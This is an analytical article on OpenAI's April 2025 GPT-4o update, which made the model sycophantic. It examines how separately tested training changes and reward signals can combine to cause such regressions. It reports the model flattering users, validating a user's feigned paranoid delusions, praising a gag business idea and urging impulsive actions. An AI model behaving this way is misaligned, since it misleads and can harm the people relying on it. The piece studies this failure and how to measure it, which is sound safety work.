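# How separately tested AI model changes interact when they are shipped together

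## What OpenAI reported about the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Companies that run AI chat models keep revising them after release, and a revision usually contains more than one change. One team may have built a new way of scoring the model's answers during training, while another worked on a feature that lets the model remember earlier conversations and a third gathered more recent training data. Each team tests its own work, and the company then ships the changes to users together in a single update, as a bundle. The company hopes that changes that improved the model separately will also improve it together, but sometimes the bundle causes a regression, meaning that the model becomes worse than the previous release in some behaviour that matters.

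The best-known regression of this kind occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI's explanation was rather vague about why this update failed, though it described in unusual detail how the company builds and tests updates.

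### How OpenAI builds an update

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the company's fullest account of the incident, describes two stages of post-training, the further training that turns it into a usable chat model. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

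A reward signal is a score of this kind, and OpenAI uses many. It chooses them by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal also matters, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores best overall. Adding a signal therefore introduces a new preference and changes how much the older signals count.

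Between May 2024 and the incident, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that, for such an update, staff often test many minor adjustments to the training process independently, combine them into a single model, and then evaluate that model for launch. Each update involves new post-training, so the combined model is a new model, and good results from the separate tests can only be used to predict how it will behave. The combined model in April passed the company's usual review before launch, so the failure did not happen simply because nobody had tested the changes together.

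### What the checks found

That review includes offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI reported that the April update's results "generally looked good", especially in the evaluations that test behaviour.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, randomly assigning a small number of users to the old or the new version and comparing outcomes. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users who got the new model seemed to like it.

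*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a November 2025 New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail on this stage. Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave them to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and returned to it on more days.

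If that is how it went, OpenAI used the A/B test to help choose the bundle as well as to check it. If users like being flattered, at least in the short run, and the recipes differ a little in how much they flatter, then picking the users' favourite will tend to pick one of the more flattering recipes, whether or not the changes inside it affect one another. OpenAI does not mention this selection among candidates in its own account.

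Experienced model designers also spend time talking to each candidate before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The published accounts of these checks don't quite agree. According to OpenAI, some expert testers indicated that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried more about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By this account, people inside the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

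OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its deployment process, although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It was researching related matters, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. A sycophancy test would have been feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

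The people deciding on the launch knew that the update had good offline scores and that users in the A/B tests liked it, but also that a few experts were uneasy about it. They launched it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts' vibe checks.

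*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's explanation, points out a more basic problem with the A/B result, which is that A/B tests and thumbs ratings reward sycophancy. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, which were also among the outcomes in the A/B test. OpenAI had, in effect, trained the model towards one of the measures it then used to judge it. A more flattering version could do well on that test because of the flattery, so the favourable result was weak evidence against sycophancy, and perhaps not evidence against it at all.

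### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. In that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said it had optimised when GPT-4o saves memories, improved the model's problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made "subtle changes" to its responses so that it would guide conversations more proactively.

Users began complaining immediately. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. The model replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model calling a gag business idea genius and suggesting a $30,000 investment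 in it. When another user pretended to hold paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, they had concluded that the model's behaviour did not meet their expectations. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages, to reduce the harm quickly while the old model was still out of service. A full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o began on Monday, April 28, and took around 24 hours. On April 29 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback had finished overnight for free users and that paying users would follow later in the day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update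 after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, which dated from late March and was internally named GG, also had a sycophancy problem. To Vima likewise described it as still sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included both GG and HH. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

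The April update was plainly worse than the release before it, but some of the sycophancy was already present in that release, so the changes bundled into the April update cannot explain all of it.

### The explanation and how far it goes

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The company did not cite combined changes as a cause. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, gave much the same explanation in a Reddit question-and-answer session that VentureBeat summarised, and added that subtle shifts in training can have outsized effects.

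OpenAI first raised the combination of changes as a possible cause in its May 2 account. It wrote that the update contained candidate improvements "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The user-feedback change included the additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, which had likely amplified the shift.

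OpenAI described two mechanisms. The reward signal that restrained flattery lost influence, and a new reward signal favored agreement. Either could make a model more sycophantic without the other, and OpenAI did not estimate how much each contributed. It is easy to see how a new reward signal could weaken an older one, but much less clear how fresher data or a memory feature would do so, and OpenAI did not explain it. About memory, the company said only that it makes sycophancy worse in some cases and that there was no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy.

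It is unclear how new the user-feedback signal was. In its April 29 post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as something it generally uses to teach its models, but in its May 2 post it called the signal an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. According to To Vima, people involved in training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. Users' preferences were probably shaping the model well before April, in which case the new signal would have strengthened an existing influence.

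Later research makes this pull towards agreeable answers plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between model responses. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim on a moral or interpersonal matter. But in a collection that sampled annotators across five countries to study diverse values, the overall gap was only 1.5 points, and on the same kind of invalid claim the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often. Whether human feedback favours flattery therefore depends a good deal on who gives it and what they think they are judging. Chatbot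 Arena votes are presumably closer to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings than annotators' choices are, since they come from ordinary users picking the answer they like.

Training can amplify even a modest preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, proves that stronger optimisation against a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

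The Meta results on memory are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's remark. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the query, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic and the prompts were designed to elicit sycophancy, so the figure does not apply to ChatGPT's memory feature. The researchers also did not study the April update or measure the combined effect of biased feedback and memory, which is the part of OpenAI's explanation that most needs support.

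### Why the account cannot settle the cause

OpenAI published its explanation, which it called an "early assessment", one week after the rollout ended. The explanation does not include an ablation, which would compare the full update with a version that lacks one of the changes. It also gives no sycophancy figures for the model before or after the update, or for the models in which staff had tested the changes individually.

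Without such figures, we learn little even from the statement that each change "looked beneficial individually", since we don't know on what measure. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it does not report that anyone measured sycophancy in the single-change tests. Each change might have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and the harm in the bundle could be the sum of these small harms. Alternatively, one change could have caused nearly all of the harm, or the changes could have interacted, so that their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. OpenAI's wording is consistent with all three explanations. The difference matters for testing the next bundle, because the first two call for better measurement of each change and only the last requires testing changes in combination.

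The list of changes is also incomplete. OpenAI wrote "among others", and the release notes mention work on science problems and a more proactive manner that the May 2 account does not discuss. An OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* pointed to another possible cause, a system message with unintended effects that went out with the update. Engineers can easily test a system message separately because they can swap it without retraining anything. The emergency fix of April 27 was such a swap and the closest thing to a public experiment on a single component, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much it reduced the sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, doubted that prompting could do much, arguing that sycophancy learned in fine-tuning is embedded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

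Later accounts have tended to attribute the incident to only one of the several changes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, attributes it to the thumbs signal alone, although the sentence it quotes from OpenAI was about the combined changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also give a single cause, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account is stronger evidence than a loose paraphrase because they had spoken to many insiders, and it agrees with what OpenAI said on April 29. If it is right, the incident came mostly from one badly weighted reward and a missing test, and the other changes may have played no part. User feedback is certainly the best-supported explanation, but the reporters gave no measurements either, and did not say how the teams ruled out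 the other changes.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published any test that measures the effect of each change separately. Its release notes through August 2026 contain no such test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for the next flagship model, reports advances in "minimizing sycophancy" without re-examining the April update. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

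OpenAI has since traced another fault more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* attributes some later models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured the creatures. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered words for such creatures out of the training data. The company may have comparable unpublished findings on the GPT-4o update, which could surface through the courts or regulators. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on June 12, 2026, and that investigators want details on sycophancy, among other subjects.

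## Telling an interaction from other reasons a combined update gets worse

OpenAI suggested that changes that looked good separately may have done harm together. To check a claim like this, a developer needs to calculate how much of a combined update's result comes from combining the changes. Statisticians call this quantity the interaction.

For two changes, A and B, the calculation takes scores from four versions of the model. Let Y00 be the score with neither change, Y10 the score with A alone, Y01 the score with B alone, and Y11 the score with both. Then

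I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

I is the effect of adding both changes (Y11 − Y00) minus the effects of adding A alone (Y10 − Y00) and B alone (Y01 − Y00). *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), a guide for epidemiologists, calls the combination super-additive when I is positive and sub-additive when it is negative.

In an invented example, a model scores 70 on a test of answer quality. It scores 72 with change A, 71.5 with change B and 68 with both. A alone adds 2 points and B alone adds 1.5, so the bundle would score 73.5 if the effects added up. It scores 5.5 points less than that, so the interaction is I = 68 − 72 − 71.5 + 70 = −5.5. The bundle is worse than the old model even though both teams measured their own change correctly.

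A's main effect is the average of the difference it makes with and without B. A adds 2 points without B and removes 3.5 points with B, so its main effect is −0.75. B's main effect is −1.25. A's team saw only the +2 because it tested A against the old release, which doesn't include B.

A company that tests changes separately usually has three of the four scores before it builds the bundle. The formula can use those scores only if they come from the same test and the same starting model. Even then, a bundle that scores worse than the separate results predicted does not prove an interaction, because at least three other things can cause the shortfall.

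### Small losses, missing tests and luck

The simplest alternative to an interaction is accumulation. Suppose a company accepts any change that loses no more than 1 point on an accuracy test, and five changes each lose 0.8 points. All five pass, but the bundle loses 4 points, even though no two of them interact. The sign of accumulation is that the separate effects add up to the bundle's result, so the company could have calculated the loss without testing the changes in combination. It needed tests precise enough to detect a loss of 0.8 points, and a limit on the total loss.

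A bundle can also get worse because one change was harmful from the start and no test looked for the harm. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and found almost no improvement in accuracy. The best of 15 trained versions of one model scored 76.5, against 77.2 for the original. But before training, the models had written none of 1,000 reasoning traces in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Afterwards, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The researchers wanted this change, but an accuracy test would also have missed a harmful change of the same size.

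User ratings also miss some harms. *Invisible Saboteurs* reports an experiment in which 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one built to validate their misconceptions and one built to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. An A/B test that relied on such ratings would have missed the harm. Once someone suspects a harm like this, the company can confirm it by writing a test for it and running that test on the single-change models. If one of them already shows the harm, the company has to fix that change, and the other changes may not be contributing to the problem.

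The remaining alternative is selection on noise, where the gains measured in the separate tests were partly luck. Every score depends partly on chance, so a company that keeps only the changes with good scores will keep a disproportionate number of lucky ones, an effect known as the winner's curse. For example, two changes that do nothing might each score 71.5 by chance when the true value is 70. If the bundle then scores 70, the formula gives 70 − 71.5 − 71.5 + 70 = −3, which looks like a harmful interaction even though neither change had any effect. Repeating the separate tests would reveal the mistake, because the gains would shrink.

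Chance alone can change a model's score by several points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. Before running this check, they had spent several weeks treating the flat accuracy as a data problem and had built five more data sets to fix it.

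Three runs on one Greek benchmark are too few for other developers to judge how noisy their own training is, but they show how easy it is to misread the formula. The formula combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of I is twice that of a single score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points for one training run. That would give I a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the −5.5 in the invented example could easily be noise.

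Scores also vary when the model stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models, each run 20 times on small mathematics benchmarks with only the evaluation seed changed. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One benchmark had just 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer moved the score by about 3 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of a model entered in the Chatbot Arena rankings scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a developer who submitted both copies and published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

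### How the choice of scale creates or removes an interaction

A less obvious weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units of Y. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 5% of test prompts, and three changes each make it more sycophantic. The odds of a sycophantic answer are its probability divided by the probability of any other answer, and statisticians often describe such shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If each change adds 0.7 to the log-odds, it roughly doubles the odds.

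| Changes included | Log-odds | Sycophancy rate | Rate predicted by adding percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.94 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| One | −2.24 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Two | −1.54 | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Three | −0.84 | 30.1% | 18.8% |

Whether these results show accumulation or an interaction depends on the scale. Each change adds 0.7 to the log-odds of sycophancy whatever else is in the bundle, so the changes don't interact on that scale. They interact strongly in percentage points, where two changes together produce 3.4 points more sycophancy than the sum of their separate effects, and three produce over 11 points more.

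A claim that two changes interact means little without a stated scale. VanderWeele and Knol note that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale, because effects that add up exactly cannot also multiply exactly. In lung-cancer data they discuss, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% for those exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. The joint risk was 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects would predict, but about a fifth lower than multiplying the risk ratios would predict.

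Psychologists had this argument decades ago. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered experiments that measure memory by the probability of a correct answer. He showed that the same four probabilities could mean that people forget faster in one condition than in another, equally fast, or more slowly, depending on how memory quality translates into the chance of answering correctly. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

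An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order would eliminate it. Loftus concluded that only crossover interactions survive every such rescaling. In a crossover, a change that improves the outcome in one setting worsens it or has no effect in another. The interaction in the first example is a crossover because A raises the score without B and lowers it with B, and no rescaling that preserves order can turn a loss into a gain. The interaction in the sycophancy table is removable.

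Real sycophancy data can also contain a removable interaction. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire on which people rate how sycophantic a chatbot is. On uncritical agreement, a highly sycophantic bot scored 1.97 points above a less sycophantic one in moral conversations (4.36 against 2.39) and 1.53 points above it in personal ones (4.56 against 3.04). The difference between these gaps was statistically significant. But both bots scored higher in personal conversations, so stretching the upper end of the rating scale would make the gaps equal. The difference is therefore not good evidence that moral topics have a special effect on the sycophantic bot.

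Analysts can also find false interactions by choosing the wrong statistical model. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that conventional regressions often detect nonexistent interactions when their assumptions do not match how the outcome was measured. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns of similar problems with yes-or-no outcomes and scales that have a minimum and a maximum. Tests of language models produce many results of both kinds, such as pass rates and ratings out of five.

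A removable interaction may still be important. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) point out that reversals are rather rare, so someone who accepts only reversals as real would overlook important interactions. They also advise against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret.

For a release decision, percentages are usually the right scale because they correspond to how many answers or users are affected. The model in the table gives users sycophantic answers 30.1% of the time, even though the effects of the changes add up on the log-odds scale. VanderWeele and Knol argue for the additive scale in public health for the same reason. In their lung-cancer data, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives than starting with non-smokers' homes, although the risk ratio for asbestos is larger among non-smokers.

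The best scale for predicting a bundle from separate tests is one on which the effects add, if such a scale exists. Log-odds are a reasonable first guess for changes to reward signals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. This training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the reward is the sum of two signals, each signal contributes its own factor, so the log-odds between any two responses shift by the sum of the shifts each signal would cause alone.

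For sycophantic answers as a group, this additivity is exact if the two signals vary independently both among the sycophantic answers and among the rest. Real signals may well not be independent in this way, and real training only approximates the ideal. The same theory implies that the change in the sycophancy rate is proportional to both how strongly the reward favours sycophancy and p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate. The same push can therefore change the rate by very different amounts. A push of 0.7 adds 4.6 percentage points to a model that starts at 5% and 16.8 to one that starts at 50%.

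Some measurements support the guess, though for a different sort of change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) pushed small language models towards particular personas by putting examples in the prompt and altering the model's internal activity at the same time. They used a formula that adds the two effects in log-odds, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour on data held out from the fitting. The formula no longer held when the alterations were too strong, and in some other models altering the internal activity had no clear effect. Both methods act on a finished model while it runs, so these results are only weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains several changes into one model.

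### Why a gradual shift can look sudden

In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, a small extra push could change the model's behaviour a lot once it was near the tipping point, because probabilities change fastest around 50%. A threshold in the measurement can produce an even sharper jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if a score rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a cut-off, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1.

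If users complain only when more than a quarter of answers are sycophantic, none of the three changes in the table causes complaints alone, and neither does any pair, since two changes together reach only 17.6%. All three together reach 30.1% and cause an outcry. Someone who counted only complaints would infer a three-way interaction that even a test of every pair had missed, whereas measuring the sycophancy rate would have shown it rising from the first change onwards.

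People seem to overlook mild sycophancy and notice the strong kind, but the evidence is only suggestive. In the debugging experiment, 71% of students said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots. In the study for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic bots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. However, the debugging chatbots were meant to differ only in whether they agreed with mistaken beliefs, which is harder to spot than gushing praise. Neither study increased sycophancy in small steps to find the point at which people notice it.

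Some jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but leave others in place. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) traces certain jumps to the random seed. In its experiments, training runs fell into two clusters, one good and one poor, and the chance of landing in each changed gradually with model size. This held even for continuous measures. The Greek results look a bit like this, with two runs near 76 and one far below. A developer who trains a bundle only once could get a run from the poor cluster and blame the combination.

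Overshoot can create a crossover even when the underlying effects add. Suppose users are happiest with a flattery level of 1, and two changes each raise it by 1.5 from a starting level of 0. Satisfaction might be 76 with neither change, 79 with either and 64 with both. The interaction in flattery is zero, but the interaction in satisfaction is −18, and no order-preserving rescaling of satisfaction can remove it. Loftus's rule does not cover this case because it applies only when more of the underlying quantity always moves the measured score in the same direction.

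This could plausibly happen with sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of decision, some of them after chatting with an AI model. When they prompted the model to be more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a bundle of changes that each make a model slightly more sycophantic could easily overshoot that level. However, their sycophantic version was much more sycophantic than the models on the market, so the experiment provides little evidence about small steps past the optimum.

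### Which explanations fit the GPT-4o update

Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the formula to the April update, because the company hasn't published any of the four scores for sycophancy. An interaction is possible, but the public evidence can be explained without one.

The case for an unmeasured outcome is much stronger, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams blamed a single overweighted feedback signal. The missing test explains why OpenAI launched a sycophantic model, but it would explain this equally well if the sycophancy had come from an interaction or from many small harms. To explain why the model was sycophantic, someone would have to show that the feedback signal caused the harm without the other changes.

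There was no sycophancy test with a set tolerance, so the changes did not accumulate in the strict sense, where each one passes a test by staying just within its tolerance. Small harms that nobody measured could still have added up inside the bundle. There is better evidence that sycophancy built up over successive releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The late-March version that OpenAI later restored was also sycophantic. If the company compared each release only with the one before, sycophancy could have risen a little each time without any single comparison looking alarming.

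Luck in the measurements cannot be the main cause. HH beat several other candidates in its A/B test, so its measured popularity was probably somewhat inflated. But an inflated score does not make a model flatter people, and HH's flattery was obvious. Luck in training is harder to rule out. If sycophancy varies between training runs, as accuracy did in the Greek experiments, the A/B test may have selected a run that happened to be more flattering, rather than a recipe that makes models more flattering. OpenAI could check this by repeating HH's training recipe with new seeds, but it has not reported doing so.

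A threshold may partly explain why users began complaining almost immediately. The change from the March version could have been modest rather than a sudden break, and just large enough for people to notice. Overshoot fits less well, at least on the measures OpenAI used, because HH did so well in the A/B test. But users in the test may have come to like it less later, or the people who complained may have had different tastes.

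OpenAI said after the incident that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. If it kept the models it used to test the changes separately, it could run those evaluations on them and learn a good deal about which explanation is right. Any developer needs the following data to tell the four explanations apart.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
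| Interaction | Scores with neither change, each alone and both, on a stated scale and over repeated training runs | The bundle differs from the sum of the separate effects by more than chance would explain |
| Accumulation | Precise separate effects, including losses too small to fail a test | The separate losses add up to the bundle's loss |
| Unmeasured outcome | A new test for the harmful behaviour, run on each single-change model | One change already shows most of the harm alone |
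| Selection on noise | New training runs and new test prompts for the changes that scored well | The separate gains shrink, and the smaller gains predict the bundle's score |

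## Adding a reward signal to an existing mixture

Reinforcement learning combines the scores from multiple reward signals into one number per response. Depending on how the scores are combined, new signals can reduce an older signal's influence or outweigh it. This could explain how the April changes weakened OpenAI's primary reward signal, but OpenAI has not published the formula or weights it used for GPT-4o.

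### From several scores to one update

The usual method begins with a weighted sum. If n signals score response j, and the developer has given each signal a weight w, the response's total reward is

R_j = w₁r₁ⱼ + w₂r₂ⱼ + … + wₙrₙⱼ

The total means little until the training procedure compares it with the totals of other responses. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16 of them, and converts each total into an advantage:

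A_j = (R_j − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

A response with a positive advantage did better than the group's average. GRPO then updates the model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Let s be the probability that the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average, over all tokens and responses, of

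min( s × A_j , clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_j )

This makes tokens from above-average responses more likely and tokens from below-average responses less likely. The clip function limits s to a narrow band around 1, set by ε (0.2, for example), so that changing the model too much in one step brings no benefit. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

The update uses only A_j, not the separate signals, so the model cannot learn from any distinction lost in the sum or the division.

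### How three harmless signals can reverse a preference

Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1.0 lower than an equally good plain one. Three teams each build a new signal for some other purpose, and each signal happens to score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. With all weights at 1, the net reward for flattery is −0.6 with any one new signal, −0.2 with any two, and +0.2 with all three. Tests of each signal alone and of every pair would correctly show that the mixture still penalises flattery, even though it rewards flattery when all three are included.

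To see what this might do to a model, take the idealised training from the previous section, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × reward). Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are flattering and β is 2.

| New signals | Net reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 3.3% |
| One | −0.6 | 7.0% |
| Two | −0.2 | 14.4% |
| Three | +0.2 | 27.2% |

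Each signal adds 0.8 to the log-odds of flattery, so on that scale the signals' effects add up without interacting. Whether a signal passes its own test depends on which model the team uses as a baseline. Flattery falls from 20% to 7.0% compared with the starting model, which gives the team no reason to worry, but it more than doubles compared with the previous release, which had only the primary reward.

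GRPO can make the reversal much more abrupt because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four answers that differ only in that one is flattering, a net reward of −1.0 for the flattering answer gives it an advantage of −1.5 and the others +0.5 each. A net reward of −0.2 gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward. Adding one or two of the new signals therefore doesn't change what the model learns from this group, but adding the third changes the flattering answer's advantage from −1.5 to +1.5. Tests of single signals or pairs would not detect this three-way interaction. Real answers also differ in correctness and style, which keeps the standard deviation from shrinking so much, so real training probably falls somewhere between this case and the table.

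Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) also warn, in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, that training on a combined reward can give very uneven results when most of the objectives are similar and a minority conflicts with them. In one experiment, they trained models to generate DNA sequences meant to be active in three types of cell. The model trained on the combined reward scored 0.71 and 0.72 for two of the types but only 0.27 for the third. The third type may simply have been harder, though, since their own method, which is designed to reduce such unevenness, scored only 0.30 on it.

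A developer can check for tipping before training anything. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the covariance between endorsement of the user's belief and the reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the starting model's answers. The covariance for a weighted sum of signals is the weighted sum of their separate covariances. The developer could therefore sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, label which ones endorse a false belief, score them all with every signal, and add up the weighted covariances. In the example above, this would reveal the change of sign at the third signal. However, the calculation describes only the start of training, because the covariances can change as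 the model's answers change.

### How added signals dilute the primary reward

New signals can weaken the primary reward even if they are unrelated to flattery. Suppose all the signals, including the primary reward, are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The sum of n signals then has n times the variance of one, so its standard deviation is √n times as large. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which gives the primary reward a coefficient of 1/√n in the advantage. This coefficient is 1 with no added signals, 0.71 with one, 0.58 with two and 0.5 with three.

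Three neutral signals would therefore halve the push against flattery but could not reverse it. With enough training, the model might still learn to avoid flattery. But if training stops after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the weaker push will probably leave more flattery in the final model.

Dilution is worse when the new signals resemble one another. If the three added signals always match, their sum has nine times the variance of one signal, and the primary reward's coefficient falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32. A company could easily do this by accident by adding rewards for thumbs-up ratings, continued conversation and friendly tone, which may all favour similar answers.

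### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a different loss of information in GRPO. In its example, two responses to one prompt each receive two pass-or-fail rewards, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. A response that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on only one.

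Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A_kj = (r_kj − mean of r_k in the group) / (standard deviation of r_k in the group)

A_j = w₁A₁ⱼ + w₂A₂ⱼ + … + wₙAₙⱼ

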